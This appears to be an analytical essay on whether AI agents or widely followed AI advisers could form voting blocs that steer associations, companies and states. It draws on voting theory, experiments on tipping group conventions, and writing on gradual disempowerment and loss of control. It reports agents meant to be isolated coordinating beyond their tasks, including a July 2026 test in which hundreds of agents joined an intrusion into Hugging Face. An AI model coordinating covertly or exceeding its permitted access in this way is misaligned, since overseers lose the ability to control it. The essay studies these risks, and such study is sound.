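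Current evidence suggests that different AI tools disagree too much to form a single bloc by accident, at least in contested votes, but that they agree when they work from the same rules. Estin and colleagues expect smaller institutions to rely on the same few public chatbots instead of building their own systems, so these institutions are the most likely to vote alike. Shared voting policies would make this more likely.

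Owners can also stop following a source of advice more easily than they can remove a large shareholder. JPMorgan ended its reliance on ISS and Glass Lewis through an internal decision, without a proxy contest. But it had the money to build a replacement and staff who could judge the advice, which small investors usually lack. Iwasaki (2025) warned that more AI in proxy advice could weaken accountability, even as it made the advice more consistent.

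## Experiments on how many AI agents it takes to move a group

In Leech's model, a bloc adds its own votes to the count but doesn't change anyone else's. Real blocs can also change other people's votes, as Rockefeller's did in 1929. An AI agent, a program built on a language model that can act by itself over many steps, might also win over members of a group by joining their discussions. Researchers have tested this by mixing AI agents with people. They have also placed a committed minority, members who hold one position whatever the others do, in a group that had already settled on something. Only some of the experiments used human subjects, and none of the groups made a binding decision.

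### People and AI agents in the same group

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game in which people recruited from Chinese universities played with AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the members at random and showed both partners the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes. Each wrote one English sentence describing it, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more when the sentences were similar. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AI agents were in the group.

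The table gives the average similarity of the final descriptions, which would be 1 if they were all identical.

| AI agents | People | AI share | Similarity at the end | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | 0.59 | People |
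| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.73 | People |

Three agents seem to have helped the people agree on a description of their own, while eight or twelve made agreement harder. With 18 agents, the group agreed about as well as the all-human group, but it settled on the agents' kind of description. The group with three agents ended up comparing the figure to real things, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". The group with 18 listed the figure's parts, using words such as "triangle" and "square".

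It took fewer agents to influence the group's vocabulary than its ideas. Chen and colleagues adjusted their measure of word contributions for the number of agents and people, so 50 per cent would mean that the average agent and the average person contributed equally. Agents making up a third of the group scored 60.7 per cent, which means an agent had about one and a half times the influence of a person. The eight agents together therefore probably supplied less than half of the final words, although Chen and colleagues wrote that they contributed 60.7 per cent.

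The experiment's main weakness is that the participant numbers imply only one group for each AI share. Members of a group influence one another for 40 rounds, so a chance event early on can affect all 24 final descriptions. The drop in agreement from three agents to eight is therefore a difference between two groups. The statistical tests treat members as separate observations, so they make the drop look more certain than it is. All the groups described the same figure, and all the agents ran on models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. The participants were also probably writing in a second language, which may have made them more willing to copy a fluent partner.

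### Why the agents' agreement with one another mattered

Before anyone had seen a partner's sentence, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than the people's. The agents ran on the same model and had learned from the same text. People took up their partners' wording more than agents did in the first 20 rounds, and they changed their own descriptions more over the whole game.

The people therefore started out scattered and kept meeting agents who wrote nearly the same thing each time. Means thought a large minority stake could be a nucleus for scattered shareholders' votes. The agents' shared wording worked in a similar way, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

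Chen and colleagues tested this explanation with three more groups, each with 8 agents and 16 people. They told the agents in one group to copy their partners more. That group agreed about as much as before, but the agents' influence on the ideas in the final description fell relative to their influence on its wording. They told the agents in another group to keep to their own descriptions. Agreement fell by about 10 per cent, and the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on wording more than doubled. The ratio would also rise if their influence on wording fell, so this result does not prove that stubborn agents had more influence overall.

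The third group used a smaller, weaker model, whose descriptions varied more from round to round. Agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73, slightly above the all-human level, and the ratio fell. This supports the view that the stronger agents' influence came from their consistency, although each comparison again rests on a single group.

### How people reacted to partners they took for AI

After the game, each person reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether the partner in each had been a human or an AI, and rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, after adjusting for how similar the descriptions were and for some other differences. They were more willing when the description was close to their own or to the group's average.

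In the group with 18 agents, the reluctance disappeared. Its six human members were nearly 0.9 points more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. But people with many AI partners agreed less with their group's final description than people with few did. Chen and colleagues concluded that the agents had prevailed more through pressure to conform than persuasion.

Money may explain much of that pressure. In the group with 18 agents, a person's next partner was an agent 78 per cent of the time, so writing like the agents was the best way to earn more. A shareholder gets no such reward for voting with the others. The evidence of reluctance is also uncertain, because the questionnaire recorded guesses. People may have guessed "AI" when they disliked a sentence, which would produce the same pattern.

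AI systems can also change opinions by argument. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bai, Voelkel and others in which messages written by language models persuaded people on policy issues. The agents in the tangram game did not argue for anything, and influenced the outcome just by repeatedly describing a shape in the same way.

### Groups made up entirely of AI agents

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations made up entirely of AI agents. The simulations used nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on subjects ranging from cats versus dogs to immigration. In a typical run, 50 copies of one model each held one of the two opinions. At each step the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no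 memory of earlier steps and gave no reasons.

Two things determined the answers: how strongly the agents followed the majority, and which way they leaned of their own accord. The chance that an agent chose opinion A fitted the formula

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where m is A's lead (the fraction supporting A minus the fraction supporting B), β is the strength of majority-following, and h is the agents' own lean towards A. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. A lean of 0.1 affects an agent as much as an extra 10-point lead would.

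Suppose β is 2, the agents have no lean, and the group is split 70 to 30 in favour of A. Then m is 0.4, and the next agent chooses A about 83 per cent of the time. The majority grows until about 98 per cent of the agents support A. If the group had started 30 to 70, almost all of the agents would have ended up supporting B. A group can settle on either opinion if β is above 1 and the lean is small enough, even if it would always choose A from an even start. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opinion it would not have chosen from an even start, whichever opinion that is. Misalignment was possible for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with a version of Gemini and about 30 per cent with a version of ChatGPT.

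The same theory gives the number of committed agents needed to overturn a settled opinion. The table applies it to a group with β = 2.

| Ordinary agents' lean | Committed agents needed, as a share of the ordinary agents | As a share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 towards the new opinion | 4% | 4% |
| 0.1 towards it | 11% | 10% |
| None | 19% | 16% |
| 0.1 against it | 28% | 22% |
| 0.2 against it | 40% | 28% |

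De Marzo and colleagues write that in some cases fewer than 10 per cent of committed agents were enough to tip groups of 50 or more. The percentage is relative to the number of ordinary agents, so 10 per cent would mean 5 committed agents alongside 50 others. They don't say how many such cases there were. By their formula, the threshold is that low only if the ordinary agents already lean towards the new opinion, as in the first row, or follow majorities weakly. With β at 1.2 and no lean, less than 4 per cent would be enough. They write in their discussion that the easily tipped cases lie deep inside the range of conditions in which both opinions are stable, but their formula gives the lowest thresholds near the edge of that range.

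### What happened after the committed agents left

In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents that favoured letting people define their own gender over classifying them by biological sex. The 50 changed their opinion and kept the new one after the researchers removed the 35. No agent remembered the campaign, but the new opinion lasted because each agent still saw a list on which most others held it.

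A second test, on renewable energy, used 225 committed agents. After they left, the group returned to its earlier opinion because it leaned too strongly toward that opinion for the other one to be stable.

The theory implies that a change can last wherever both opinions are stable, as in every row of the table above, so a small group could cause a lasting change. But in the example that De Marzo and colleagues show, committed agents made up 41 per cent of everyone present, so it shows that a change can last but not that a few agents can cause a lasting one.

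He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in simulated online discussions. Their position paper, *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, argues for a research programme, and its simulations are meant only as a demonstration. The 200 simulated people were language models with profiles based on Reddit users' posting histories. Eighty AI agents argued against each group's expected majority for 50 rounds.

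| Topic | Position the AI agents took | Support without them | Support with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The same number of agents converted about a third of the group on one topic and almost nobody on another. In a separate test on abortion, He and colleagues withdrew the 80 agents early. Withdrawing them after 10 rounds left opposition 1 percentage point higher at the end than it would otherwise have been, and withdrawing them after 30 rounds left it 5.5 points higher. The 5.5-point effect is less than half the 12.5-point effect in the table, although He and colleagues describe withdrawing the agents after 30 rounds as equivalent to leaving them in place.

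He and colleagues give inconsistent thresholds. They state that ratios below one AI agent to 20 people had no effect, and that the majority opinion steadily declined above one to five. But in their own runs, 20 agents among 200 simulated people, a ratio of one to ten, also had no detectable effect. An effect first appeared at 40 agents, which puts the threshold somewhere between one to ten and one to five.

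Another of their tests casts doubt on any threshold based only on the number of AI agents. They placed a single AI agent among 50 simulated people. When nobody saw its posts, 10.4 per cent of the group ended up against abortion, compared with 42.9 per cent when everyone saw them. The result depended on how much of what people read came from the AI. De Marzo and colleagues likewise noted that their own agents respond to the opinions they see, not to the group's true make-up.

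### The human baseline

The usual figure for how large a committed minority must be to change a human group's convention comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). Estimates from earlier theories ranged from 10 to 40 per cent of the group, but nobody had been able to vary the minority's size in a controlled test.

Researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round the members met in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name and who made up 15 to 35 per cent of the group.

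In the five groups where this minority was 21 per cent or less, an average of only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name by the end. In the five where it was 25 per cent or more, most of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the minority that failed.

Centola and colleagues warned that 25 per cent was not a universal figure. Their theoretical model predicts a lower tipping point if people remember fewer past rounds. Their participants had no attachment to either name, whereas people defend many real customs for emotional reasons. When they added a bias towards the old convention to the model, the minority needed was only slightly larger, but this result was calculated rather than observed in an experiment.

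In a later review of earlier studies, *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) found similar average tipping points of 24 per cent in simulations and 27 per cent in empirical work, within a range of 10 to 43 per cent. These figures count only cases in which a new norm went from a minority to a majority, so they don't show how often similar minorities fail.

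*Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to explain the range. In the model, the minority needed can be very small if individuals are slow to change their views, and it also depends on the size of the groups in which people meet.

Penalties for standing out can also keep a norm in place. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied laboratory societies whose members' preferences changed gradually. Each person weighed the benefit of leaving the old norm against the penalty for differing from the others. A model based on that choice correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 per cent of the societies. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and kept a norm that was bad for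 them. How easily an AI could move such a group would therefore depend on the penalty as well as the number of agents.

### The same game with AI agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming game with AI agents in place of people. Groups of 24 or 48 copies of one model chose between two letters and scored points for matching their partners. Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one.

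The share of committed agents needed to move a group ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In a group of 48, 2 per cent is a single agent. In groups of another model, Llama 3.1, the agents abandoned one of the letters without any committed agents. The researchers had found no preference between the two letters when they first tested the agents one at a time. A preference appeared only after the agents had built up a history with several partners.

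In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the thresholds for many pairs of words, using four other language models. In groups running on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3 per cent could replace one emotion word with another, but changing back took more than 63 per cent. Some changes were impossible with any number of committed agents. Most of these figures come from a mathematical model of large groups, which reproduced their direct simulation results.

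They also found that the threshold settles at a fixed percentage once a group is large enough. The square-root rule therefore fails for these groups, as it does under a common swing, because the agents copy one another instead of choosing independently.

These results make 25 per cent a poor guide to groups of AI agents. The papers are also not fully independent of one another, because Andrea Baronchelli, a mathematician at City St George's, University of London, co-authored the human experiment, the 2021 model of group size and both studies of AI naming games.

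### Do separate AI agents act as a bloc?

Copies of the same model can act as a bloc without agreeing to. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI agents chose between two roads after receiving a tip. The experiment had 24 rooms of 20 players, of whom 5, 10 or 15 were AI agents. In all-human groups, 51 per cent followed the tip, compared with 3 per cent in all-AI groups. In the mixed rooms, at most 2 per cent of the agents followed it. So in a room with 15 agents, nearly three-quarters of the players were almost certain to take the same road.

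People changed their choices in the mixed rooms, but many of the 230 who estimated the share of AI agents in their room were far off, especially when agents were the minority. The reluctance that Chen and colleagues found can do little to protect people who can't tell how many of the others are AI.

Nearly all the AI groups in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, and different models might not act together so easily. Ashery and colleagues found that different models favoured different letters, and Flint and colleagues found that which word displaced which also varied by model. Chatbots also gave conflicting advice on contested board elections. A group with several models could still contain a bloc, but its size would be the share of agents running on one model or on models that lean the same way.

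A shared goal can also lead agents to coordinate. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 AI agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate, and the other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users. In one version the ten knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to discuss and vote on what to do.

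The agents that only knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as closely as those that held meetings. They supported one another's posts, and their messages became more alike. This is good evidence that such agents need little organisation once they share a goal, but the researchers had given them that goal. Rival investors' agents would have different instructions, and the simulation does not test whether they would cooperate.

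Flint and colleagues cite one observed case in which agents went beyond their instructions. The agents were supposed to run in isolation, but they discovered a shared channel and worked out how to communicate and coordinate within hours. Within days they had converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that agents meant to be isolated can still act together.

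## How much influence an AI would need to steer an institution

Rockefeller controlled Standard Oil of Indiana for years with about 14.5 per cent of its votes, and the directors of the Pennsylvania Railroad kept their seats with less than 1 per cent. There is a five-step argument that an AI might steer an institution in much the same way.

1. The formal power to decide lies with many people, such as shareholders, members or citizens.
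2. Few of them use it attentively. Some do not vote, and others follow whatever advice reaches them.
3. An AI whose copies act alike, or whose advice many people follow, moves a set of votes in the same direction, and those votes form a bloc.
4. Because the other votes are scattered, the bloc can decide most results with much less than a majority.
5. The same scattering makes it hard for everyone else to combine and remove the bloc.

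### Where the argument comes from

Writers on AI risk have defended most of these steps separately, usually while arguing for something else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work of running them. Elections continue and citizens remain formally sovereign, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. As in company elections, the people with formal power don't closely examine how it is used, but the cause is different. Small shareholders ignore votes because studying them isn't worth the time. The politicians in this future may care a great deal, but they delegate because the AI does the work better and because rivals who delegate would overtake them.

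Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, gives some support to the claim that AI agents form a bloc. He points out that seemingly separate agents may share a model, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. He is writing mainly about AI agents that do scientific research, but shared errors would also push agents' votes the same way. He opens with what is probably the incident Flint and colleagues cited, in which agents meant to be isolated began to coordinate. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up tasks. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

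Some 500 of the agents did not take part, and it is unclear whether they declined or were busy elsewhere. Either way, the number of agents at work was a poor guide to the size of the group that acted together. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a legal perspective in *How to Count AIs*. In their invented example, a household's AI assistant tries to speed up the internet connection by making seventeen copies of itself and consulting other companies' models, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network. They ask how many actors the story contains, and answer that a cluster of copies may share one set of goals, have competing goals or have a mixture of the two.

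No one in this literature seems to defend the claim that a small bloc is enough to steer an institution. Kulveit and colleagues don't need it, because they expect ordinary incentives to move decisions to AI without any coordinated bid for power. The claim comes from voting theory, specifically Penrose's 1946 finding that as an electorate grows, a group voting together needs a smaller share of the votes to sway the outcome. Uzunova (2021), in *Penrose and the Indifferent Crowd*, argues that Penrose developed his measure to address acute social issues of the Cold War that went far beyond voting in legislatures. Applying it to AI is therefore more reasonable than it looks, but his result still depends on everyone else voting independently and at random.

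*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest match on removal. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and one way a group can lose control is by being unable to "come together" to choose goals. The paper does not connect this to low turnout or scattered votes, as Means did, but the same difficulty protected the Pennsylvania's directors.

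Their definition also reveals a gap in the five steps. Somebody with working control wants particular results, but an AI whose advice leans one way because of its training may not want anything. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. Members of an institution might therefore stop getting the decisions they would have chosen, even though nobody was steering. To steer in the full sense, an AI would need an aim that lasts from one vote to the next, either its own or one supplied by a person who can set its direction.

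### An association of 10,000 members

Suppose an association has 10,000 members with one vote each and decides yes-or-no questions by simple majority. Many members consult the same AI before voting. Some always follow its advice, and these followers are the bloc. All other members decide for themselves, whether or not they have read the advice. How many followers does the AI need for its side to win 95 per cent of the time?

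If the other members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the square-root rule gives a number of about 160, or 1.6 per cent of the membership.

Real voters do not vote independently and at random, as the square-root rule assumes. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the rule on American presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000. If one state has 100 times as many voters as another, the rule predicts that the percentage gap between the two parties will be a tenth as large in the bigger state as in the smaller one. The curve that best fits the data implies that it will be about half as large. American legislative elections and national elections in Europe showed the same weak relation between size and closeness.

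They also checked that the square-root rule fails in real elections because voters' opinions shift together, as when a recession or a scandal moves many voters at once. They took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts, removed the national swing, and shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states, which removed the state and regional swings as well. The rule then fitted almost perfectly.

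A convenient size for the association's common swing comes from their example of an election with 10,000 voters, in which a forecast puts one side at 52 per cent with a standard error of 3 points. The table applies a 3-point swing and several levels of opposition to the AI's side among the members who think for themselves.

| How the other members lean | Followers needed, no common swing | Followers needed, 3-point swing |
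|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 160 (1.6%) | 910 (9%) |
| 52–48 against the AI's side | 540 (5%) | 1,230 (12%) |
| 60–40 against | 1,790 (18%) | 2,310 (23%) |
| 80–20 against | 3,810 (38%) | 4,120 (41%) |

The swing matters most when members have no settled view, and it raises the requirement nearly sixfold in the first row. Opposition matters most when members have made up their minds. If 80 per cent of the independent members reject a proposal, the AI needs about two-fifths of the whole membership, which is not much less than a majority. The argument from scattered voters therefore applies mainly to decisions on which people are divided or indifferent, including many choices of officers, auditors, rules and suppliers.

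The figures in the first row are small compared with the 6 to 25 per cent of votes that an ISS recommendation seems to move. An AI at the top of that range could win nearly every evenly divided question in the association, and most of those where the other members split 60–40 against it. An AI at the bottom would do well only where members had no strong opinion. A bloc of 1,000 followers would win a single evenly divided vote about 97 per cent of the time, but ten in a row only about 70 per cent of the time.

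### When the AI causes the swing

The swings discussed so far have come from outside, but an adviser that most members consult could also cause one. Kirsch's *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* models a common swing as a "common belief", a number between −1 and 1. At 0.1, for example, each voter has a 55 per cent chance of voting yes. Kirsch has in mind a belief shaped by a dominant church, ideology or tradition, or by a person who dominates the media.

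If 10,000 people vote independently, the typical gap between the two sides is about 80 votes. A shared belief that produces 3-point swings raises it to nearly 500. With a million voters, the typical gap is about 800 votes if they vote independently and about 48,000 with the shared belief.

An AI that could set the common belief would hardly need followers. If the other members were independent and evenly split, advice that raised each person's chance of voting its way from 50 to 51 per cent would make its side win about 98 per cent of the time. Nobody would be obeying the AI, and almost no individual could tell that its advice had made a difference. Against a 3-point swing from other sources, the advice would have to raise everyone's chance to about 55 per cent, still a modest effect on any one person. But it would have to reach nearly everybody and push them all in the same direction, and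 the chatbots that Kekst CNC tested could not reliably give the same advice from one day to the next.

Low turnout helps the AI only if its followers are more likely to vote than independent members. If both groups vote at the same rate, the followers' share of the votes cast does not change. An AI that casts votes on its users' behalf has an advantage because those votes are always cast. Suppose that all the followers vote and only a quarter of the others do. With a 3-point swing, the AI then needs about 250 followers instead of 910 when the others are evenly split, and about 710 instead of 2,310 when they lean 60–40 against it.

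### The majority can revolt

The voters outside the bloc can still legally outvote it. In the association, suppose that 1,000 followers always vote, and that a quarter of the other 9,000 members vote and split evenly. The AI's side then wins by 2,125 votes to 1,125. Opponents can reverse this by getting just over 1,000 of the 6,750 members who didn't vote, about 15 per cent, to vote with them. That takes a lot of work, but ordinary campaigns manage it.

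Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that writers on gradual AI risk have forgotten such campaigns. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out organised resistance, so that the public passively loses its influence. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked revolt, from the Luddites who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who struck in 2023, partly over the use of AI. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than textile workers were.

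His history also supports the other side. He concedes that the direct effect of the Luddites and of the machine-breaking Swing Riots of the 1830s was often short-lived. The revolts show that people notice and object, but not that their objections succeed.

A revolt's power depends on what the rebels can withhold. The association needs its members' dues, and Childs needed people to keep eating in its restaurants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have listened to their citizens largely because they needed their taxes, labour and military service. Governments that live on oil royalties have less need to listen. A state that taxed the profits of AI companies and policed its streets with AI could ignore a protest that would bring down a government today. Majorities could still vote, but they would lose the leverage that strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient soldiers have given them over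 governments.

So the revolt objection is convincing for a club, a company or a union in a society that otherwise works as it does now. It becomes weaker as AI replaces the people whose cooperation the institution needs. Jedlička may be right that this replacement would meet much conflict before it was complete.

### Rival blocs and rival AI systems

At Liberty, two equal stakes on opposite sides left neither holder in control. An equal opposing bloc would do the same in the association. If the other members are evenly split with a 3-point swing, a bloc of 1,000 wins 97 per cent of the time when no bloc opposes it, 78 per cent if 600 members reliably vote the other way, and half the time if the two blocs are equal.

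Users of different AI systems could supply that opposition without intending to. Suppose the 1,000 followers are split 500, 300 and 200 among three systems that sometimes give different advice. The side that the largest system backs wins as follows.

| Advice from the other two systems | Net bloc | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the largest | 1,000 | 97% |
| The smallest disagrees | 600 | 86% |
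| Both disagree | 0 | 50% |

Competition between AI companies therefore provides some protection, provided their products differ on the questions that matter. Törnberg's warning about shared training data also applies to systems from different companies. He recommends that institutions choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and record each judgment before the reviewers see one another's. An association could cheaply do the same by publishing advice from several systems side by side.

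Competing AI systems may take the same side on some questions. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of companies, employees and service firms whose incomes depend on AI, opposed by a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. AI companies that compete for customers share an interest in fewer restrictions on their products, and Kulveit and colleagues note that they already have reason to oppose some regulation. Otherwise competing systems might all lean the same way on a proposal to limit the association's use of AI, for example, though members would probably be unusually alert on that question.

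### Courts, regulators and professional duties

The law limits what anyone can do with control, however they got it. Delaware, for example, requires a company's directors to be human, so an AI could steer a Delaware board only through people who owe duties to the company and can be sued by shareholders. A fund manager who follows an AI's advice is still responsible for the vote.

These duties work best when a court can identify who made a harmful decision. Arbel and colleagues think AI makes this hard. Courts need to connect each AI's action to a responsible person and, as AI agents act with less supervision, to tell the agents apart so that penalties fall on the right one. They propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run, whose every legal act would carry a digital certificate. Applied to voting, this would make one kind of bloc visible, since a court could see how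 many shares A-corps held and who owned the A-corps.

The A-corp scheme would not catch an AI that only gives advice, because each follower votes in their own name. It might even make voting blocs more unified. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems that run an A-corp to share control only with systems that have the same goals, since a manager with different goals could squander the company's money. They favor this because a coherent agent responds predictably to the threat of damages. But coherence also makes an AI that owns property a more capable voter, which is a problem for anyone worried about blocs.

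Regulators may find it even harder to see what AI does inside the companies that make it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) observe that developers use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and that there appeared to be no rules for this stage. But they also reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that in most of them, the word "deploy" could cover a developer's internal use. Some definitions included it explicitly. Whether internal use is regulated therefore depends largely on how regulators interpret existing laws.

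Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who review an AI's decisions may need other AI systems to understand them. They also doubt that institutions will reliably correct one another, because harmful influence can spread just as well through the same channels. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth for decades to shape public policy and attitudes. Having the state redistribute the profits of AI would protect people's incomes but leave them dependent on the state's goodwill.

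That reasoning shows how checks can fail, but some checks on companies have worked. Senate investigators exposed Stewart, and the SEC made Musk give up Tesla's chairmanship. In both cases, someone could point to a particular false statement. Advice slanted slightly across hundreds of reasonable-looking decisions gives an investigator less evidence.

### Many institutions are harder to steer than one

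An AI that could run one association could not necessarily run a country. Jedlička objects that stories of gradual disempowerment assume AI will spread fairly uniformly across the world, although institutions differ greatly. He contrasts the European Union's stricter rules and stronger worker protections with China's tight political control and the lighter American approach, and expects AI to develop at different speeds and along different paths in each.

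How much protection diversity gives depends on whether the steering has to succeed everywhere. Suppose the AI's side has an 80 per cent chance of winning in each of 20 associations, and opinion in each moves independently. It then has about a 1 per cent chance of winning all 20, but a better than 99 per cent chance of winning at least 11. Diversity therefore makes complete control very unlikely but does little to prevent widespread influence. The institutions that hold out matter a great deal if they include the courts or the electoral commission, but not much if they are all sports clubs.

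Differences between institutions can also disappear. Jedlička discusses how early choices become hard to reverse because so many others have adapted to them. Before the American Civil War, railways in the United States used more than twenty incompatible track gauges. The Union's victory helped make one of them the standard, without anyone having to control every railway. If offices, regulators and courts adopt the same few AI systems because their software has to work together, the advice they get could become uniform even where the laws stay different.

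Kulveit and colleagues add that influence in one institution can spread to others. A company can spend AI-driven profits on lobbying, and a change in the law can then raise its profits further. They present this as a tendency and do not estimate how fast it would happen, so it is unclear whether local resistance would come soon enough to stop it.

### AI tools for organising the scattered majority

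This argument depends on organising being expensive, and AI may make it cheaper. If AI cut the cost of research, legal drafting and letters by nine-tenths, the stake at which a proxy contest breaks even would fall by the same proportion, from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent in the earlier example. Many more shareholders hold stakes of that size, so more could afford to challenge a board.

The same tools might also find members who share a grievance, or tell each member how a dull proposal affects them. The representatives that Fulay and colleagues describe would make a small bloc easier to beat, as long as each one followed its own owner's opinions.

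Incumbents can buy these tools too, and may have more money and a better list of members. Cheaper letters also mean more letters competing for the same amount of attention. Another difficulty, raised by the July 2026 incident, is that AI agents can organise themselves more easily than people can. Those agents exchanged nearly 60 messages and files each during the tests, whereas few of the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders probably ever wrote to one another.

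An independent supplier also matters because members who use an AI to organise against its own influence have to trust it to pass on their messages and describe their case fairly. A shareholder who wants to remove the board but has to use the board's mailing list is in roughly the same position.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI, on balance, to favour those who already have power, because it could give states unprecedented influence over culture and so make it harder for people to coordinate. No experiment has settled this. The outcome may differ by institution, with AI helping challengers more when cost holds them back than when fear does.

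### Losing control before anyone sees harm

A bloc that wins by a small margin is hard to notice. In the association, if 1,000 members follow the AI and the rest split evenly, the average result is 55 to 45, which any member would take for ordinary disagreement. The AI's side would win vote after vote, which is some evidence of influence. If its advice had no connection with the results, it would match ten in a row about once in a thousand times. But an adviser that was good at predicting what members wanted would have the same record. Similarly, ISS may agree with its clients as well as influence them.

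A membership organization could test whether an AI's advice changes votes by giving a random group of members the advice only after they had voted, and comparing their votes with everyone else's. Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Either kind of measurement would have to begin while the members were still content, because a comparison needs people who don't yet rely on the AI.

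Meanwhile the bloc can win small decisions that make later ones harder to reverse. Suppose the association lets a simple majority change its voting rules, and the AI's side passes a proposal requiring a two-thirds majority to alter any existing policy. It might present this as a safeguard against hasty decisions, and it might be one. Before the change, opponents could overturn a policy by bringing in 15 per cent of the members who had stayed at home. Afterwards they would need about 46 per cent. Every member would still have a vote, and the rules would still let the members reverse everything.

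According to Chin and colleagues, a group in control must be able to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do about it, act, and change its goals. The members might fail to notice a problem because their information comes through the AI. They might notice it but fail to agree on an alternative, or agree but fail to get enough people to vote. Any one of these failures is enough for the members to lose control, and none requires a highly intelligent AI. Chin and colleagues say that losses of control of this general kind have long been possible, and the company cases support this.

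An institution can also lose the skills it would need to work without the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in abilities that they think AI will soon replace. An association that dismissed its policy staff when it adopted the AI could still vote to stop using it the following year, but it would have nobody to write the papers for the next meeting. JPMorgan, by contrast, could drop its outside advisers in a single decision because it had the staff and money to replace them.

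Stix and colleagues describe the most abrupt scenario, in which a developer that used its best AI systems to speed up its own research might gain power faster than outsiders could detect, and then disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly. This is more a warning about missing oversight than a forecast, because it depends on very capable future systems and a developer that nobody is watching.

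Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". Scattered votes can make such a loss several times harder to reverse, but they leave the right to reverse it intact, and the Childs shareholders and Rockefeller's allies overcame obstacles of that sort. The loss would be permanent only if something else also happened, such as the state ceasing to depend on its citizens or people losing the skills to govern without AI.

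An arrangement can also become harder to reverse as time passes. Musk's pay plan survived largely because nobody could undo the six years of work he had done under it.
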